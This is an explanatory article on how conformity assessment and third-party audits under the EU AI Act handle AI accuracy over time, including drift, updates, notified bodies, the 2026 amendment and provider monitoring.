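# Third-party audits under the EU AI Act: what they can and cannot verify about AI quality over time

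## What the AI Act requires and who checks it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for systems in sensitive uses and products, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models (those that can do many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots).

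The Act classes AI systems in the sensitive categories as high-risk. Annex III lists uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing and biometrics. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside check of that product. The Act puts most duties on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer.

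Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Sometimes an independent organisation does the checking, but for most of the uses in Annex III the provider does it itself. In both cases, much of the evidence dates from before the sale, and the system can become less accurate afterwards.

### Auditing procedures and testing products

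An audit is a structured check of an AI system or its maker against stated criteria. A third-party audit is one done by a body independent of the maker. A snapshot audit uses evidence from one date or a short period.

An auditor can examine a provider's procedures or test the product itself. For a tool that ranks job applicants, an auditor examining procedures reads the provider's written policies, interviews staff and asks for records. If the policy is to retest the tool every three months on fresh applications, the auditor will want to see the last four test reports. An auditor testing the product runs the tool on applications that experts have already judged and counts how often the tool and the experts disagree.

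Reviewing a provider's procedures and testing its tool can lead to different conclusions. A provider with tidy paperwork may sell a poor tool because its tests measure the wrong thing, while a careless provider may have a good tool on the day of the test. Both methods are limited as checks on quality over time. A test result applies to the version and cases the auditor used. A sound retesting routine keeps working after the audit, but confirming that the routine exists doesn't measure the tool itself.

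The Act uses both. Article 17 of the Council of the EU's final 2024 text requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning a documented set of policies and procedures. These must include test procedures "before, during and after the development" of the system, the frequency of those tests, a way of managing modifications, and post-market monitoring, which is the provider's own collection and analysis of performance data after release. When an independent body does the conformity assessment of a biometric system, it examines both this quality management system and the product's technical documentation.

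### Quality over time, and five ways to lose it

The Act defines the performance of an AI system as its "ability" to "achieve its intended purpose", according to the consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This definition is too loose to measure, so let A(t) be the share of correct outputs among the cases that reach the system at time t. (Where outputs are not simply right or wrong, another score can replace this share.) A(t) depends only on the cases arriving at that time, their correct answers, and the system as it runs at that time. A snapshot audit estimates A for a single date. Quality over time is A(t) over the whole period the system is in use, and degradation is a fall in A(t), whatever the cause.

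There are five causes worth keeping apart. For the hiring tool they might look like this:

1. The world changes. Employers start to want skills that hardly existed when the provider trained the tool, and the patterns it learned no longer pick out good candidates.
2. Users change. Recruiters who bought the tool for office jobs begin to use it for warehouse jobs, or applicants begin to write their CVs with chatbots.
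3. The provider updates the system. The new version ranks engineers better and nurses worse.
4. A supplier replaces the underlying model. The provider built its tool on another company's general-purpose model, that company swaps in a new one, and the rankings shift although the provider has touched nothing.
5. The serving software develops a fault. This is the code that carries inputs to the model and outputs back. A bug that cuts off every CV after the first page would do a lot of damage without any change to the model.

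The first two causes change the cases the system handles, and the other three change the system itself. Engineers call the first kind of change drift, which means a change over time in a system's inputs (the chatbot-written CVs) or in the relation between inputs and correct answers (the new skills).

Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" after release triggers a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change to the AI system that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Drift is not a change to the system, so on a plain reading, accuracy could fall a long way through drift alone without triggering a new assessment, though the provider would still have to monitor the system and correct it if it no longer conforms. An unplanned update by the provider can meet the definition. It seems a supplier's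 change of model can too, provided the provider finds out about it. A software fault does not fit the definition well, since the natural response is to repair it rather than reassess the product.

The 2026 amendment to the Act helps somewhat with suppliers. In the Official Journal text, Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The article does not name advance notice of a model change, so a careful provider would have to write it into the contract.

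### Article 15

Article 15 is the provision of the EU AI Act that most directly addresses AI quality over time. It requires providers to design and develop high-risk AI systems so that they reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Accuracy is how often the outputs are right, and robustness is how well the system handles errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. Providers must also declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

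Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for any of this. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose. There is good reason to leave the number out, since one figure could hardly suit both a tool that ranks job applicants and one that looks for tumours. But without a number, the word "consistently" has no measure either. A provider might declare an accuracy of 92% for a tool that is 88% accurate a year later. Article 15 does not specify how large a fall would count as a breach, over what period to measure it, or which cases to use.

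Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. An outside auditor can retest that declared figure, but what the retest shows depends heavily on which metric the provider chose. Overall accuracy can hold steady while accuracy for older applicants drops, and Article 13 requires performance on specific groups to be reported only "when appropriate".

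It is unclear whether Article 15 requires a system to keep performing well after sale or only requires the provider to design it to do so. The first reading seems stronger, because the requirement to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle would otherwise have little effect after the first day. Article 44 also covers the case of a system that "no longer meets" the requirements, and Article 20 obliges a provider to act at once when it has reason to think that a system already on the market does not conform. However, Article 15 is worded in terms of how providers design and develop systems, which suggests a single judgement before sale. On that reading, a well-built system that later degrades for unforeseeable reasons might never have broken the rule. No court has settled the question, because the requirement does not yet apply.

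Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. In a feedback loop, a system's outputs influence what it later learns from, which can make it worse over time. If the hiring tool learns from recruiters' hiring decisions, and recruiters hired the candidates it ranked highest, its early mistakes become training data.

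Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such, so a user who finds that a general chatbot has become worse at arithmetic cannot rely on it. Under the 2026 amendment, the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 may also be limited for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

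### The state of the standards

In EU product law, technical standards usually supply the detail that the legislation leaves out. Those who follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are responsible for writing the AI Act's standards through their joint committee on AI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked them for standards on accuracy, robustness, risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and other subjects.

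Work on the standards is late. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in support of the Act in July 2026. EN 18286 covers the quality management system of Article 17, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The other standards are further behind. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), did not go out to national standards bodies for comment until May 2026. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on standards, lists EN 18286 as published, but risk management and the first part of an "AI trustworthiness framework" as still under development. The major published documents on its list cover conformity assessment, data governance, environmental sustainability, the competence of AI ethicists and quality management,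 but not accuracy or robustness.

Providers of high-risk systems have a harmonised standard for organising their procedures, but they do not yet have one for measuring accuracy, either at release or over time. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as a framework for governance, "life cycle control" and documentation, so an auditor can use it to ask whether a provider retests its system. Guidance on how to sample cases for the retest, and on how large a fall in accuracy should cause alarm, belongs in a standard on accuracy. It is not yet clear whether the standard now in preparation will cover either point.

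A decision to speed up the development of standards makes gaps in their first editions more likely. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result at the comment stage may skip the formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The first edition may therefore neglect performance over time even if someone pointed out the problem in the draft. If standards do not arrive, the Commission can use Article 41 to adopt "common specifications", its own technical rules with the same legal effect.

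### Who checks what

The assessment route depends on the system's category and, for some categories, on whether standards exist. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Internal control is a conformity assessment that the provider does itself.

| What is checked | Who checks it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in Annex III, points 2 to 8 (such as critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit, policing, migration and justice) | The provider, by internal control | From 2 December 2027 |
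| High-risk biometric systems (Annex III, point 1), if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems, if standards are missing or the provider has applied them only in part | A notified body; for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, a market surveillance authority | From 2 December 2027 |
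| High-risk systems in products under Annex I, Section A (such as medical devices and toys) | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I, Section B (such as machinery) | Whoever the product law names; most of the AI Act does not apply directly | Under the product law |
| General-purpose AI models | The AI Office, with no conformity assessment; external evaluators also test some models with systemic risk | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

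For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the Act requires no outside auditor. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 43*, providers in these areas follow an internal control procedure, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A company that sells software for ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers examines its own product and declares that it conforms. Any outside check comes later, chiefly from the market surveillance authority, the public body that checks systems already on the market and can order corrections or withdrawal. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to these seven areas, but it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work.

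A provider of a high-risk biometric system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, in showing that the system meets the technical requirements of Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 would not be enough, because it covers Article 17. If no other standards or common specifications arrive before December 2027, every provider of such a system will need an outside assessor. Once the delayed standards appear, some providers will be able to choose internal control instead, which would reduce the number of third-party audits.

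Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's technical requirements added. A system counts as high-risk under Annex I only if the product law calls for a third-party assessment. Even so, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation, not every such product has to go to a notified body. If product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessor, the manufacturer keeps that option, provided the standards or common specifications it applies also cover all the AI Act's technical requirements.

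Conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models. The most capable are classed as having systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. External evaluators are independent organisations that test models with systemic risk.

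The AI Office also supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a model developer sells a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office supervises the tool instead of the national authority, but the developer still does the conformity assessment itself, through internal control. If a system supervised by the AI Office needs third-party assessment, the Commission has a notified body do it on its behalf.

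### The 2026 amendment and its dates

The dates in the table come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators did this mainly because standards were missing and member states were slow to create national authorities. The timetable for general-purpose models did not change. Their providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

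As of December 2026, the Act has not yet required any provider to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment. Claims about how well these assessments will detect degradation are therefore based on the text of the law and on experience with other products.

Many systems will stay outside the rules even after the new dates. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment's recitals apply this to the type and model, so a provider that sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 may go on selling copies of the same design for years without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The rule is awkward for quality over time because an old system that drifts stays exempt if its provider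 leaves it alone, but may come under the Act if the provider redesigns it to restore the lost accuracy.

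## The case for certification by notified bodies

Certification companies argue that AI systems should be checked in the same way as lifts, toys and medical devices. An outside expert examines the product before sale and withholds the certificate if it falls short. The expert then returns at intervals to check that the manufacturer still works as it said it would. Europe has relied on this arrangement for decades, and supporters cite that record as the main reason to use it for AI, although notified bodies have failed badly with some medical devices.

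TIC Council (2026), the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, wants regulators to permit new methods such as continuous monitoring, remote validation and simulation "without diluting the core values of third-party assurance". The industry is therefore open to more than occasional audit visits. While the Act was still a draft, the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA (2023) complained that lawmakers and standards committees had given up on real guarantees of how AI systems function. It also warned that opt-outs for stand-alone systems could lead to unequal treatment of similar products.

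These organisations sell the service they recommend. Every category of AI system that moves from internal control to a notified body brings them new customers, and those customers are the companies they have to judge. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies with contracts with the providers. (They work for the German accreditation body, the public authority that vets such organisations, so they are not complete outsiders either.)

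Still, the argument for an outside check has merit regardless of who makes it. A provider that assesses its own product has a strong incentive to resolve doubts in its own favour. A notified body sees the products of many providers, has a legal right to data that customers and journalists never see, and can keep a product off the market. How much this helps with quality over time depends on what the notified body has to do before and after sale.

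### What a notified body examines

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page reproduces the full procedure, which combines assessments of the provider's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. The full procedure applies only to high-risk biometric systems, but parts of it also apply to regulated products under Annex I.

Some casinos use a camera system to recognise gamblers who have asked to be kept out. It is a remote biometric identification system because it identifies people at a distance, without their involvement, by comparing their faces with a database. Suppose its provider needs an outside assessment because the harmonised standards are still missing.

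The provider chooses a notified body and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. It submits the documentation of its quality management system, a list of all the AI systems it covers, and the technical documentation for each. The body then checks the quality management system against Article 17. For the casino system, it would examine how the provider tests new versions, who approves them, and what happens when a casino reports a missed face. If the body approves the quality management system, the provider must maintain it and report any planned changes to it.

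The notified body then examines the technical documentation. According to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, this must include the system's version, its design, the origin of its data, its accuracy for specific groups, signed and dated test reports, an argument that the chosen metrics are appropriate, and the plan for post-market monitoring. The monitoring plan matters most for quality over time, because the body can object to a weak plan before the product is on sale. A casino will notice a false alarm when the guard stops the wrong person, but nothing alerts it when the system misses a face. If the provider plans to count only false alarms, a good assessor will ask how it would find out that the system has started to miss people.

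The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data sets where its task requires it, if necessary by remote connection. It can check, for example, whether the test photographs look like images from a dim gaming hall or like passport photos.

The notified body may also ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". Otherwise, Annex VII does not require the body to run the system.

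A notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and found them insufficient. It must also make a reasoned request, and the law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. Most certificates will therefore probably rest on documents, data sets and the provider's own test results.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate with its conclusions, the data needed to identify the system, and any conditions for the certificate's validity. If it does not, the body refuses and gives detailed reasons. A provider whose training data fail the requirements has to retrain the system before reapplying. Notified bodies must tell one another about the certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw, so a provider cannot take a rejected system to another body without that body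 knowing of the refusal.

This procedure is largely familiar to industry. Jacobs and colleagues found that it largely mirrors "Module H1", one of the EU's standard product approval procedures from 2008. The European association of accreditation bodies has recommended that notified bodies applying Annex VII meet the standard for product certifiers, because the work goes beyond auditing the management system. The detailed evidence requirements are newer. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, describes a draft European standard, prEN 18285, which sets out assessment phases and the types of evidence for each requirement of the Act. Without such a standard, two notified bodies could reasonably ask for quite different tests of the same system.

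### After the certificate

A certificate is valid for at most four years for a system under Annex III and at most five years for one under Annex I. The provider can have it extended by up to the same period each time if the system passes a reassessment.

The notified body must carry out periodic audits to make sure that the provider keeps to its approved quality management system, though Annex VII sets no interval for them. The provider must let auditors into the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems, and share all necessary information. During these audits, the body "may carry out additional tests" of the certified systems.

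That "may" makes testing optional. Since the body can also accept the provider's tests before sale, the casino system could obtain its certificate and stay in use for four years without the notified body ever running it. A conscientious body would presumably want to see the product work, but testing costs money, the provider pays, and a body that always insists on tests may lose customers to one that does not.

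An audit of procedures can still uncover degradation indirectly. If the provider retests the system every quarter and the share of listed gamblers it recognises has fallen from 97% to 91%, the auditor will find the figures in the test reports. If the provider has stopped retesting, the auditor can object to that. Degradation is harder to detect when the provider retests with the same photographs every quarter, because unchanged software will normally get the same score each time, however much worse it has become at recognising the people who walk into the casino. To catch this, the auditor has to ask where and when the provider got the photographs, but Annex VII contains no instruction to do so.

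A notified body has real power if it finds a problem. Under Article 44, when it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, as far as is proportionate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. This applies whether the system degraded on its own or the provider made it worse with a bad update. The provider can appeal the decision.

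It is hard to decide when a system "no longer meets" the accuracy requirement, because the requirement doesn't include a number. The provider could argue that 91% is still appropriate for a casino. A notified body could avoid this argument by setting a threshold in the certificate's conditions for validity, such as recognising at least 95% of listed gamblers in a fresh sample each year. Annex VII appears to allow such a condition but doesn't require one.

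### How certification deals with change

This procedure allows for changes to the product. Under point 4.7 of Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change to the AI system that could affect its compliance or intended purpose, whether the provider plans the change or learns of it in some other way. The body then decides whether the system needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

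A new assessment is necessary if the change is a substantial modification under Article 3(23), that is, an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The threshold for reporting is lower, since the provider has to report a change that *could* affect compliance, and the notified body then determines whether it does. This is sensible because the provider would otherwise judge its own updates.

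Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The description must explain the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant, and the documentation must include test reports for the planned changes. American regulators use a similar approach for medical software, in which a predetermined change control plan specifies the expected changes and the method for making them safely.

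How well these rules protect quality depends on the kind of change, as the casino system shows.

**A planned retraining.** The provider intends to retrain the system every three months on new images. It writes this into the documentation, along with the source of the images, the test that each new version must pass, and a way to return to the old version. The notified body approves the plan. Each retraining that follows the plan is then a foreseen change, and the certificate remains valid without a new assessment. (Point 4.7 has no express exception for planned changes, so a cautious provider might still report each one, but the body has in effect already assessed them.)

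Over a four-year certificate there would be 15 such retrainings, and the notified body will have examined the plan for them but possibly none of the resulting versions. An assessor who overlooks how the plan words its accuracy limit could approve a steady decline. If the plan allows each new version to be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the one before, 15 retrainings could lower accuracy by 7.5 points without breaching the plan. If the plan instead compares each version with the one the body originally certified, the total permitted loss is half a point.

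The casino system's provider sends images over the internet to another company's face-matching model. One night, that company installs a new version without notice, and it is worse at matching older faces. This changes the system after release in a way the assessment did not plan for. The definition of substantial modification does not depend on who makes the change, so the casino system needs a new assessment if the replacement affects compliance. The provider must also report the replacement to the notified body after learning of it.

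The rule is adequate as written, but a provider cannot report a replacement it never notices, and Annex VII sets no deadline for reporting. The provider's best protection is a clause in its Article 25(4) agreement that requires the supplier to give notice of model changes. The amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), strengthened this protection a little by making breaches of that article subject to fines. But if the agreement does not cover model changes, a supplier that makes one without warning may not have breached anything.

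The system becomes less accurate even though its software and cameras stay the same, because the gamblers grow older than they were in their database photographs. It misses 3 in 100 of them at release and 12 in 100 three years later.

Like other drift, this does not trigger a new assessment. The provider does not have to report it under point 4.7 either, because that point also covers only changes to the AI system. The certificate stays valid until its expiry date unless somebody intervenes.

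The Act also requires the provider to carry out post-market monitoring, which should reveal the decline. If the system no longer conforms, Article 20 obliges the provider to correct it. If the decline creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also inform the authorities and the notified body that issued the certificate, which can then suspend the certificate under Article 44. But each of these steps depends on someone noticing the decline, usually the provider. The notified body has no duty to run its own tests to look for it.

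Retraining the system on recent photographs to restore its accuracy may cause a provider more legal trouble than letting the accuracy decline. If the provider did not plan the retraining in advance, it is a change that may well affect compliance, so the provider has to report it and may have to pay for a new assessment. A provider that does nothing avoids both, at least until an auditor or a regulator discovers the decline. The best remedy is to include such retraining in the original plan.

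### Whether an updated system is still the same one

A certificate applies to a particular system, so someone has to decide when the system in use is no longer the one that was certified. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act's test for this is "substantial modification". The initial assessment establishes what the system is for and what counts as working properly, monitoring tracks whether it still works properly, and after a substantial modification the law treats it as a new system.

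Ferrario's main example is a system that sorts patients in a hospital emergency department into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and changes the explanations it gives to doctors. Hospital engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system. Many of the doctors disagree and want a full reassessment.

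To settle such disputes, Ferrario proposes comparing three things between the two dates: the system's function, the requirements it must satisfy (its "trustworthiness profile"), and how well it satisfies them (its "trustworthiness level"). If all three are the same, it is the same system. The new constraints and explanations changed what the hospital's system is supposed to do well, so by this test it is a new system unless the provider planned the changes. A notified body that looked only at accuracy would miss this.

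The proposal also differs from the Act on the ageing photographs. If the system recognises far fewer people than before, its level has dropped, and by Ferrario's criterion it is no longer the same system, even though nobody has changed it. The Act requires a change to the system itself. Ferrario presents the theory as a clarification of the Act's logic, but here it looks more like an argument for amending the Act. As a practical rule, the criterion would need to tolerate some variation, since no deployed system performs identically on any two dates. Ferrario offers it as a conceptual tool rather than a tested procedure.

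Ferrario also points out that the Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when two copies of a stand-alone system count as the same. The hospital's provider has licensed the system to twelve institutions. If engineers at one of them have modified their copy, evidence from the other eleven may not apply to it. A notified body that visits the provider's offices will see the provider's version, not the modified copy.

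Permitted changes can also do damage. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, examine updates after which users cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. They note that retraining, recalibration, software updates and shifts in performance for particular groups can all be permissible without a new conformity assessment and still alter how far people should rely on the result. For example, guards at the casino might learn over two years that a match score above 80 is nearly always right. A retraining within the plan could then leave overall accuracy unchanged but make scores of 80 wrong a third of the time, and the guards would still be stopping people at 80.

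Ferrario and Hatherley suggest that providers track how a system's behaviour changes and inform a given group of users when the change passes a threshold, meaning it is large enough to affect their decisions. They oppose announcing every update because users would soon stop reading the announcements. A notified body could check for such a scheme when it examines the quality management system. The idea is promising for certification because it deals with changes too small for a reassessment, though Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate it with a medical example and have not tried it on real users.

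### Products under Annex I

Medical devices and other products covered by Section A of Annex I follow the procedure in their own product law. Article 43(3) adds some parts of Annex VII to that procedure, and which parts it adds affects how the notified body learns about changes.

As amended in 2026, the article lists point 3 (the quality management system), points 4.3 to 4.5 (documentation, data, tests and access to the model), the paragraph of point 4.6 on retraining when the training data do not meet the requirements, and point 5 (periodic audits). It does not list point 4.7, so the provider of an AI system in a medical device has no duty under Annex VII to report each change to the system that could affect compliance.

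Two other rules fill part of the gap. Point 3.4, which still applies, requires the provider to report intended changes to its quality management system and to the list of AI systems that system covers. If a manufacturer's approved procedures specify yearly retraining of its tumour detector and it decides to retrain monthly, it has to tell the notified body. Point 3.4 would not require it to report one unplanned retraining under unchanged procedures. Article 43(4) also applies to all high-risk systems, so a substantial modification still requires a new assessment. But without point 4.7, the provider is the first to judge whether a modification is substantial, unless the product law requires it to report the change. Medical-device law has such rules, so the omission of point 4.7 matters most for products whose own law is less demanding.

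A similar doubt applies to tests during periodic audits. Point 5.3 permits additional tests of systems that have a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". Notified bodies issue this certificate under a paragraph of point 4.6 that Article 43(3) does not apply to Annex I products. On a literal reading, then, the power to run these tests may not extend to those products. A court would probably consider the purpose of the audits and allow the tests.

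The 2026 amendment improved the position overall. Writing before it became law, Jacobs and colleagues found that several procedures available under product law include no mandatory audits of the quality management system. A manufacturer could choose one of these and have no outside body examine its organisation, including its post-market monitoring. By adding points 3 and 5, legislators brought those audits into the assessment of AI in such products. The Commission can still limit this where product law already gives equal protection, because the power to narrow the Act's requirements for regulated products extends to Article 17.

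BSI, the British standards and certification organisation, objected to a draft of the amendment that removed the references to points 4.3 to 4.5. It argued that notified bodies would no longer be able to review or test data sets for these products, and could therefore miss bias or gaps in the data. The final law kept the references. BSI had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it was right that an assessor who cannot see the data will struggle to judge accuracy.

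If the law covering a product does not require third-party assessment, the AI in that product is not high-risk under Annex I, however much risk it adds. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical software that informs decisions where an error could kill the patient. Medical-device law puts this software in the highest risk class but exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment unless they are implants, so the AI in it is not high-risk under Annex I. Supporters of certification see this as a reason to extend third-party checks to more products.

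### Systems already on the market

Certification will also miss many systems that are on sale before the rules apply. Under Article 111(2), the casino provider would not need a certificate to keep selling a face-recognition system launched before December 2027, as long as the design stays the same.

A "significant" change in design ends this exemption, and the provider must then comply in full, including with the conformity assessment. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of notified bodies for medical devices, applies the same rule to medical AI that requires an outside assessment. According to recital 177 of the Act, a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. That test is hard to apply when an older system is retrained, because it depends partly on what the provider planned in the initial conformity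 assessment. An older system has never had one, so there is no approved plan or assessed version to compare the retrained system with. If retraining on new data does not change the architecture or purpose, a provider can argue that the design has not changed.

The exemption also gives providers a reason to launch quickly. A provider with a nearly finished biometric system could avoid the cost of certification by selling one copy before December 2027.

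### Capacity

Certification can only work if there are enough competent bodies. Member states designate them, and the preparations are late. The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation cite delays in setting up conformity assessment at national level as one reason for postponing the rules. The Commission has to publish an up-to-date list of the bodies designated under the Act, which readers can check for the current number.

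The total on that list will not show how many bodies can assess a particular system, because a body may only assess the types of AI system for which it has been designated. The amendment introduced codes for these designations, with separate codes for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and others for underlying technologies such as systems that process images or systems built on generative AI. The casino provider, for example, could not use a notified body that only had codes for medical devices.

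Bodies that are already designated under a product law in Section A of Annex I may also assess the AI in those products, provided that the authorities have checked their independence and technical competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body can use a single application for both designations where the product law provides for it.

The recitals and Article 43(3) do not quite match on how long the existing bodies keep this power. According to the recitals, they should have it for 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028. The requirements for Annex I products only apply from 2 August 2028, so on that reading the power would lapse six months before anyone had to use it. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. The article is the binding text and makes better sense, but bodies that delay their applications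 are taking a risk.

Biometric systems have no such shortcut, because the bodies that assess them need a designation under the AI Act from the start. The rules for these systems also apply eight months earlier, from December 2027. If the technical standards are still missing then, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need an outside assessment at about the same time. A shortage of assessors would delay products and weaken the case for sending hiring or credit systems to notified bodies, since the Commission has to consider the bodies' capacity before it extends the requirement.

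Under Article 75(1e), notified bodies also carry out the third-party assessments for which the AI Office is responsible, which will add to demand for their work. These assessments will mostly concern biometric systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, or that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a body that does it badly.

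In an ordinary Annex VII assessment, the provider chooses the notified body. Under this arrangement, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body, so assessors are less able to win customers by being lenient. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

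## The case for monitoring by providers under public supervision

For most of the uses in Annex III, the Act leaves quality after release to the provider, and public authorities intervene when something goes wrong. Supporters of this arrangement, including industry associations, argue that nobody outside the company knows the system as well. A provider that hosts its own hiring tool can see every application, score and software change the same day. It can compare this week's scores with last week's and reverse a bad update within hours, while a notified body might visit once a year. It also doesn't have to hand thousands of CVs to another organisation.

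The Commission gave more cautious reasons when it proposed the Act in 2021. Its explanatory memorandum argued that internal checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards could be a reasonable solution, because AI regulation was at an early stage, the sector was very innovative, and auditing expertise was only starting to accumulate. Recital 125 of the final Act describes the limit on outside assessment as suitable for at least an initial phase, because professional certifiers have their experience in product safety and these systems carry different kinds of risk.

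These reasons mostly concern auditors' inexperience, so they will weaken as auditors learn. They don't address whether a provider will look hard for faults in its own product. The provider has a commercial reason to keep the product good, but the strength of that reason depends on who notices a decline. An employer will complain if its hiring tool recommends people who can't do the job. But the employer will rarely hear about good applicants whom the tool ranked last, and those applicants are not the provider's customers.

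The argument that a provider knows its own system is weakest when that system runs on another company's model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a checklist for recruitment systems that use an outside language model to read CVs and score applicants. The company that builds such a tool is responsible for its compliance, but the researchers argue that it may struggle to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, both before release and during use. They analysed legal texts and a simplified example, and did not measure how common the problem is. A provider in this position can still measure its tool's results, but if they get worse, it may have to ask the supplier why.

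### From the logs to the authorities

The Act is meant to ensure that information about a system in use reaches the provider and, in serious cases, the authorities. As a first step, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to post-market monitoring. For most systems, the provider decides which events those are.

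Suppose the hiring tool logs the time of each application, the software version and the score. The provider could then see that the average score of warehouse applicants fell from 61 to 48 over a year, and whether the fall began with a new version. Because the log contains no correct answers, someone would have to judge a sample of the applications again to find out whether the lower scores are wrong.

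The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Logs of these systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. This helps someone whom the system wrongly identified. It doesn't help with missed faces, because a miss produces no match and the minimum log need not include the image. The provider of the casino system from the previous section would have to collect more than the minimum to learn that it was missing more gamblers. (There is a good privacy reason not to store the face of every visitor, so this is not simply an oversight.)

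Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A provider that deletes its logs after six months can't compare this spring with last spring unless it kept summary figures. By contrast, it must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

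The deployer is the next source of information. Article 26 requires it to monitor the system according to the instructions for use and to inform the provider "where relevant". If it has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and notify both the authority and the provider or distributor. The provider writes the instructions, so if they contain no checks on ranking quality, an employer has little guidance on how to monitor it.

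Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies. The provider therefore cannot just wait for complaints. But the article mentions data that deployers "may" provide and gives the provider no express right to them. If the hiring tool runs on the employers' own computers and their contracts don't require them to share data, the provider may see very little, and would then lack the main advantage that supporters claim for provider monitoring.

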